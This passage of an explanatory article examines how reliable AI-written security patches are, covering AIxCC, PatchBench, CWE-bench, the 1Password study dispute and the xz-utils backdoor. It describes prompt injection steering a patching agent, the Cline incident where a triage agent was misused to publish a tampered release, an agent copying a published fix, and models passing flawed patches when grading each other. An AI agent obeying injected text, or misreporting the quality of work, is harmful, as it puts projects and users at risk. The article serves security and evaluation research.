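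Wheeler also cites 1Password's argument that judging a complex patch often takes as much understanding as writing one. If so, a maintainer who carefully reviews a complex AI patch may save no time over writing it. The advice applies to the models of 2026, and Wheeler leaves open how much better later ones will be.

OpenSSF is also helping to put these systems to use. In April 2026 it took in OSS-CRS, a framework from AIxCC that lets developers run the contest's flaw-finding and patching systems on ordinary projects. It also hosts FuzzingBrain, another tool from the contest. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that FuzzingBrain has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects since the contest. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them, and 36 had patches upstream.

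In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) promised that OpenSSF would supply people to check reports and proposed patches before they reach maintainers. He justified this with a study in which many AI patches passed every automated check but were still wrong, a failure he described as "only catchable by manual review".

The foundation had already tried this arrangement after the AIxCC final. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, chose the security company Ada Logics to reproduce the contest's 27 possible real-world flaws before anyone reported them. All 27 were reproducible, but some did not count as security problems. According to the documentation of Apache POI, a Java library for office documents, users should expect any kind of error when processing a file, so findings that consisted only of such an error did not qualify. A machine could have confirmed the errors,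 but someone had to read the documentation to see that they were not security problems. Woeste suggests that AI systems could learn to do this check.

OpenSSF therefore wants to keep human review but move part of it away from volunteers. It may not find enough reviewers, given that the AI companies' own programmes still have thousands of unchecked findings.

### Guarding against hostile code

Review has to guard against malicious contributors as well as honest mistakes. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that more attackers are planting malicious code in popular repositories. The best-known recent attempt involved xz-utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems.

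In March 2024 Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in the two latest versions of xz-utils. The backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines. Those versions had reached the test editions of several Linux distributions but not most systems in everyday use.

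The attacker had prepared for more than two years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches in 2021, when Lasse Collin was maintaining the project almost alone and without pay. In 2022 other accounts, which many investigators believe belonged to the same operation, complained that Collin was slow and pressed him to share control. He answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and eventually published the releases.

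Supporters of human review can point out that nobody independent was checking changes from the Jia Tan account. One change silently disabled a security feature by adding a stray full stop to a build file. A careful second reader might have asked why the full stop was there. In 2023 the account also weakened an automated check by getting a feature of Google's OSS-Fuzz service switched off for tests of xz-utils. Investigators suspect the aim was to keep fuzzing from exposing the backdoor.

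But reading every changed line would probably not have revealed the backdoor itself. Jia Tan hid most of it in compressed files that looked like test data, which people can't read as code. The script that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository, where a reviewer would normally look. The Linux distributions that packaged the new versions missed it too. Freund found it because he was measuring a running program's behavior and investigated a small oddity.

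The attack also shows a danger in asking too much of volunteers. An exhausted maintainer who must read every change has a strong reason to welcome a helpful stranger. Patches from a known company are safer in this respect because the sender is identifiable and has a reputation to lose. But AI makes it easier for an attacker to write the years of useful patches that could earn a maintainer's trust.

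An attacker may also be able to influence the AI agent that writes a patch. The agent reads bug reports, code comments, documentation and error messages, any of which outsiders may have written. A language model receives this material as text, just like its instructions, and does not always distinguish between them. A hostile passage could therefore steer the agent towards a patch that stops the reported crash but leaves another weakness in place. Tests for the original flaw would not reveal the other weakness, and the same passage might also mislead an AI reviewer that read it. A person reading the patch is at least a different kind of check, though a persuasive description can mislead people too.

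Attackers have already exploited an AI agent in this way. In February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an AI coding tool, after misusing an agent that sorted the project's incoming bug reports. The researcher Adnan Khan had publicly described the weakness about a week earlier. The altered version installed another AI program on users' machines and stayed available for about eight hours.

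Cline's agent sorted reports and wrote no patches, but a patching agent reads much the same material. Line-by-line review would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker published the altered version directly without needing to get a change merged. Keeping the agent away from anything that could lead to the project's publishing credentials would have protected the project better.

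## How often AI patches are correct

A flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language, shows how a patch can stop a crash without removing its cause. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the flaw, CVE-2022-1276, through the two parts of mruby it affects: the compiler, which translates a program into simple instructions, and the virtual machine, which carries them out.

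When a program passes a function up to 14 values, called arguments, the compiler places them side by side in memory. It has to pack 15 or more into an array, which is a list stored as one value. Some assignments add two values to the call, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one of its checks used 14. With exactly 13, the virtual machine received 15 separate values instead of an array. It treated one of them as the array's address and read memory it should not have accessed.

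The developers corrected the check in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check to the line in the virtual machine where the crash occurred, to confirm that the value was an array. This stopped the crash on the known input, but other functions that read their arguments the same way had no such check, so a similar assignment could still trigger the flaw. And if the first loose value was an array, it passed the new check. The virtual machine then treated that array as the whole list of arguments and computed a wrong answer, with no crash for a fuzzer to detect.

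### How patches go wrong

The mruby patch missed the root cause and was also incomplete. Other patches change what the program does for ordinary users, or add a new flaw. The planted flaws in AIxCC produced examples of each, which Zhang and colleagues describe:

- When a program was stuck in an endless loop, agents often set a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the faulty exit condition alone.
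- Agents hardened a component that reads XML files but left out one of the security settings it needed.
- A patch for the image library libavif stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edge of a picture the wrong colour.
- In systemd, an agent stopped the program from releasing the same memory twice by removing a release that it needed, so the program gradually used up memory.

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), a study by members of Team Atlanta, which won AIxCC, reports a manual review of 630 patches. Of these, 145 passed every automated check but were wrong. The most common error, found in 55 of the 145, was altering or breaking normal behaviour. The review also found 38 that treated the symptom rather than the cause and 28 with a check that was too weak. Some patches had more than one of these errors.

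Some errors came from trusting the wrong data. One Wireshark flaw arose because the program relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can set to anything. Many agents' patches still used that length. A reviewer who knows Wireshark would probably recognise the mistake, but a test would catch it only if it included a packet with the right kind of false length.

### Accuracy in AIxCC

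Zhang and colleagues counted each finalist's patches, leaving out duplicates, and the share that were correct:

| Team | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% |

Of the 202 patches, 99 (49%) were correct. Theori and Fuzzing Brain lowered the average by sending bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges, probably because of quirks in their software. Shellphish filtered its patches strictly and got a perfect score, but on only 11 patches. A system that is right 76% of the time would still get 11 out of 11 about once in 20 attempts.

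Accuracy figures in the contest often covered crashing inputs, verdicts and bundles as well as patches, and most teams did better on the other three than on patches. By that broader count, Team Atlanta was right 93% of the time and Trail of Bits 89%. Theori's crashing inputs were right 62% of the time, about twice as often as its patches. Seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final failed because of a bad patch.

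After the contest, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler agents, which did worse than the leading teams. Claude Code, a general coding agent running on a model from early 2025, produced patches that passed every automated check for 53 of the 63 planted flaws, but human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of those (38%). The other agent, MultiRetrieval, passed the checks for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected its patches for 26 of them (46%).

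A year later, newer models did better on the same flaws. Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of agent and model in February 2026. The best fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. About 20% of its passing patches were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination. The team ran each combination only once, so small differences between them mean little.

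Team Atlanta called these wrong patches "invisible to automation", but its own follow-up experiment suggests this is too strong. The researchers gave a model several passing patches for the same flaw and asked it to choose the best. Its choices were usually as good as or better than the best single agent's output, and three candidates were enough. Seeing the patches side by side seems to make a clumsy or superficial one easier to spot. However, because the model must choose one of the patches, it cannot help when all of them are wrong.

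### PatchBench

Older tests can overstate an agent's skill because the model may have seen the answers. On SEC-bench, a set of 300 publicly known flaws, OpenAI's Codex agent with the GPT-5.6 Sol model stopped the known crash in 97.3% of cases. But Shen and colleagues found that 22% of its patches closely resembled the fixes developers had already published.

PatchBench consists of old flaws moved into newer versions of the same programs, with the surrounding code rewritten to make recalling the published fixes less useful. It also includes a correct patch for each flaw, prepared by hand. On PatchBench, almost none of the agents' patches resembled the published fixes.

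PatchBench's tasks are deliberately hard. Every flaw has its root cause outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent can't find it just by following the report. In SEC-bench, 92 of the 300 flaws were like this, so PatchBench represents a difficult minority of flaws. All of PatchBench's tasks involve C or C++ code.

The researchers gave 11 agents 213 tasks from 32 projects. They first ran each patched program on the original crashing input. Next they used fuzzing to find typically a few dozen related inputs that triggered the same flaw, and ran the program on those too. Finally, they ran the project's tests and compared the program's output on harmless inputs with that of the correctly patched version.

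Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol did best, stopping the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but solving only 59.2%. The number of its patches that survived each stage shows how much the checks contribute:

| Checks passed so far | Patches remaining, of 213 | Share of these that fail a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Original crashing input | 207 | 39% |
| Related crashing inputs as well | 174 | 28% |
| Project's tests, and no new memory errors on harmless inputs | 144 | 13% |
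| Same output as the known correct patch | 126 | – |

About 39% of patches that pass the original input are wrong, compared with about 28% of those that also pass the related inputs. Fuzzing around the known crash and running a good set of tests together remove most of the bad patches without anyone reading them.

A maintainer usually can't run the last check, because it needs a correct patch to compare with. They can compare the patched program with the old one instead, but this is less reliable because a correct patch sometimes should change the output, as the mruby fix did. The 13% in the third row is therefore a better guide to what automated checks miss in practice. Shen and colleagues also reviewed the patches that passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's still left part of the root cause in place, which raises the share to about 19%.

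That is close to the 20% error rate that Team Atlanta found when it checked its best agent's patches by hand. The match is partly luck, because the two studies used different flaws, models and checks. But both suggest that about one in five patches was wrong after passing the checks a well-equipped project could run.

About half of Codex's failures in tests after the original input (41 of 81) came from adding a check near the crash that missed other routes to the same flaw. A few agents' patches deleted the troublesome code. For example, Buttercup, Trail of Bits' contest system, prevented an overflow in the network tool nDPI by removing the whole section that extracted details of encrypted connections.

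Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and all 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks. The contest systems did worse than general coding agents, even when run with newer models, partly because they were designed around the weaknesses of older ones. Team Atlanta's system solved 48.4% of the tasks and Theori's solved 29.6%.

### Other tests and newer models

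*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study that found a similar gap with a different method. The researchers tested AI patches for 112 security bugs from 84 projects against the tests that maintainers had written for the real fixes. Patches from the newest Claude model in the study stopped about 90% of the crashes but passed the maintainers' tests on about 61% of the bugs.

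In one example, a patch for the programming language PHP stopped a crash by raising an error whenever the inputs looked unusual. The patch passed all of PHP's existing tests, but the new test showed that it broke calls PHP is supposed to accept. A project that asks for such a test with every fix could catch errors that its older tests miss, although someone has to know the intended behaviour to write the test.

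The results also depended on the set-up. Telling the agent how to build and test the program raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 percentage points. One agent with web access looked up the published fix and copied its approach. In another case, the test system marked a correct patch as a failure because the agent had added a test that clashed with the maintainers' own.

The company Collinear AI tested more recent models in November 2026. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find flaws as well as fix them. The agent receives a program and a general description of the threats to that program, but no crash report. The 250 tasks cover eight programming languages and many flaws that cause no crash, such as faulty access controls. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the program still passes its functional tests.

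Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded most often, in 67.1% of its attempts. Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra were all within three percentage points of it. We can't compare these scores directly with PatchBench's 59.2%, because an agent in CWE-bench can also fail by not finding the flaw or because the model's safety filter blocks the task. Still, these models repaired about two-thirds of the programs with much less help than PatchBench's agents had.

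Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once in four attempts, but it solved only 132 (53%) all four times. Repeated attempts help a project only if its maintainers can tell which patch is right. The researchers could tell because they had written attacks and tests for each planted flaw, but a maintainer facing a new flaw doesn't have these.

### The dispute over 1Password's study

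In August 2026, 1Password reported much lower success. Its researchers had two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5, attempt 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look for the published fix. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly and 20.1% fixed it but changed the program's behaviour in other ways. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or did both.

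In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six serious and unusually difficult flaws whose real fixes required substantial changes in several places. One was "Copy Fail", which let ordinary users of a Linux machine take control of it. The researchers also gave some agents wrong information to imitate a mistaken bug report. Clean fixes rose to 31% when the information was correct and fell to 15% when it was wrong.

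In September, Trail of Bits published a critical review of the study. According to Wheeler, it found that some instructions told agents to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to test their work, and that the study used only the models' default reasoning settings. Trail of Bits also calculated that 86% of the patches it examined blocked the supplied attack, but acknowledged that this figure was far too generous as a measure of successful repair. On PatchBench, for example, Codex blocked 97% of the original inputs but solved only 59% of the tasks.

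The study's grading is a more serious problem, because the two models graded their own and each other's patches. Their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time, according to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post that draws on the paper. For Copy Fail, 248 of 783 AI patches contained a known error, and the models caught it in only 24. They also passed many Chrome patches that moved the flaw to another part of the code.

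Both of these mistakes made the AI patches look better than they were, so correcting them would lower the 26%, although the post cites them as proof that the report is false. Grading errors on the other four flaws could have made the patches look better or worse. The low agreement is also a reason for projects to be cautious about using one model to check another's patches.

1Password revised its account in October. It kept the main figures but replaced the headline, "AI-generated vulnerability patches still require expert human review", with one about the quality of the information given to models. It also acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the agents could do.

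Both companies had something at stake. 1Password used the study to launch a research lab. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the 1Password paper had criticised two patches from that programme. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that everyone who wrote the 1Password paper had previously worked at Trail of Bits, as had Hussain. The study is useful evidence that agents struggle with complex flaws and misleading reports, but its 26% figure does not apply to security patches in general.

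### Errors in human-written fixes

An error rate for AI patches is more informative when compared with the human error rate on the same flaws, which 1Password did not measure. Its paper does describe two faulty human fixes. One was the Linux maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail, which contained an off-by-one error, meaning that a number was too high or too low by one. The 248 AI patches contained the same error. The maintainers corrected theirs in the next change to the code.

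In the other case, the maintainers of freenginx, a web server, wrote their own fix instead of using a patch from Trail of Bits, and their fix allowed a visitor to crash the server. flyingpenguin concludes that the human success rate in the paper is "zero for two". Two cases are far too few to establish a rate, but they show that experienced maintainers make the kinds of mistakes people worry about in AI patches.

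When Shen and colleagues checked the developers' patches for PatchBench, they also found that some changes labelled as security fixes did not remove the root cause. One change, in the graphics library Skia, stopped the crash by altering how the fuzzer's input was read. The label came from a research dataset, so the developers may never have meant that change as the fix.

We can learn even less from these studies about how many errors reviewers catch. Zhang and colleagues and Team Atlanta relied on human reviewers to decide which patches were wrong, so a faulty patch counted as correct if the reviewers missed the fault. Those reviewers were also specialists looking for faults, and a volunteer with a queue of other reports would probably miss more. Researchers could measure how many faults maintainers miss by giving them a mix of sound and faulty patches, some written by people and some by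 AI, without telling them which were which.
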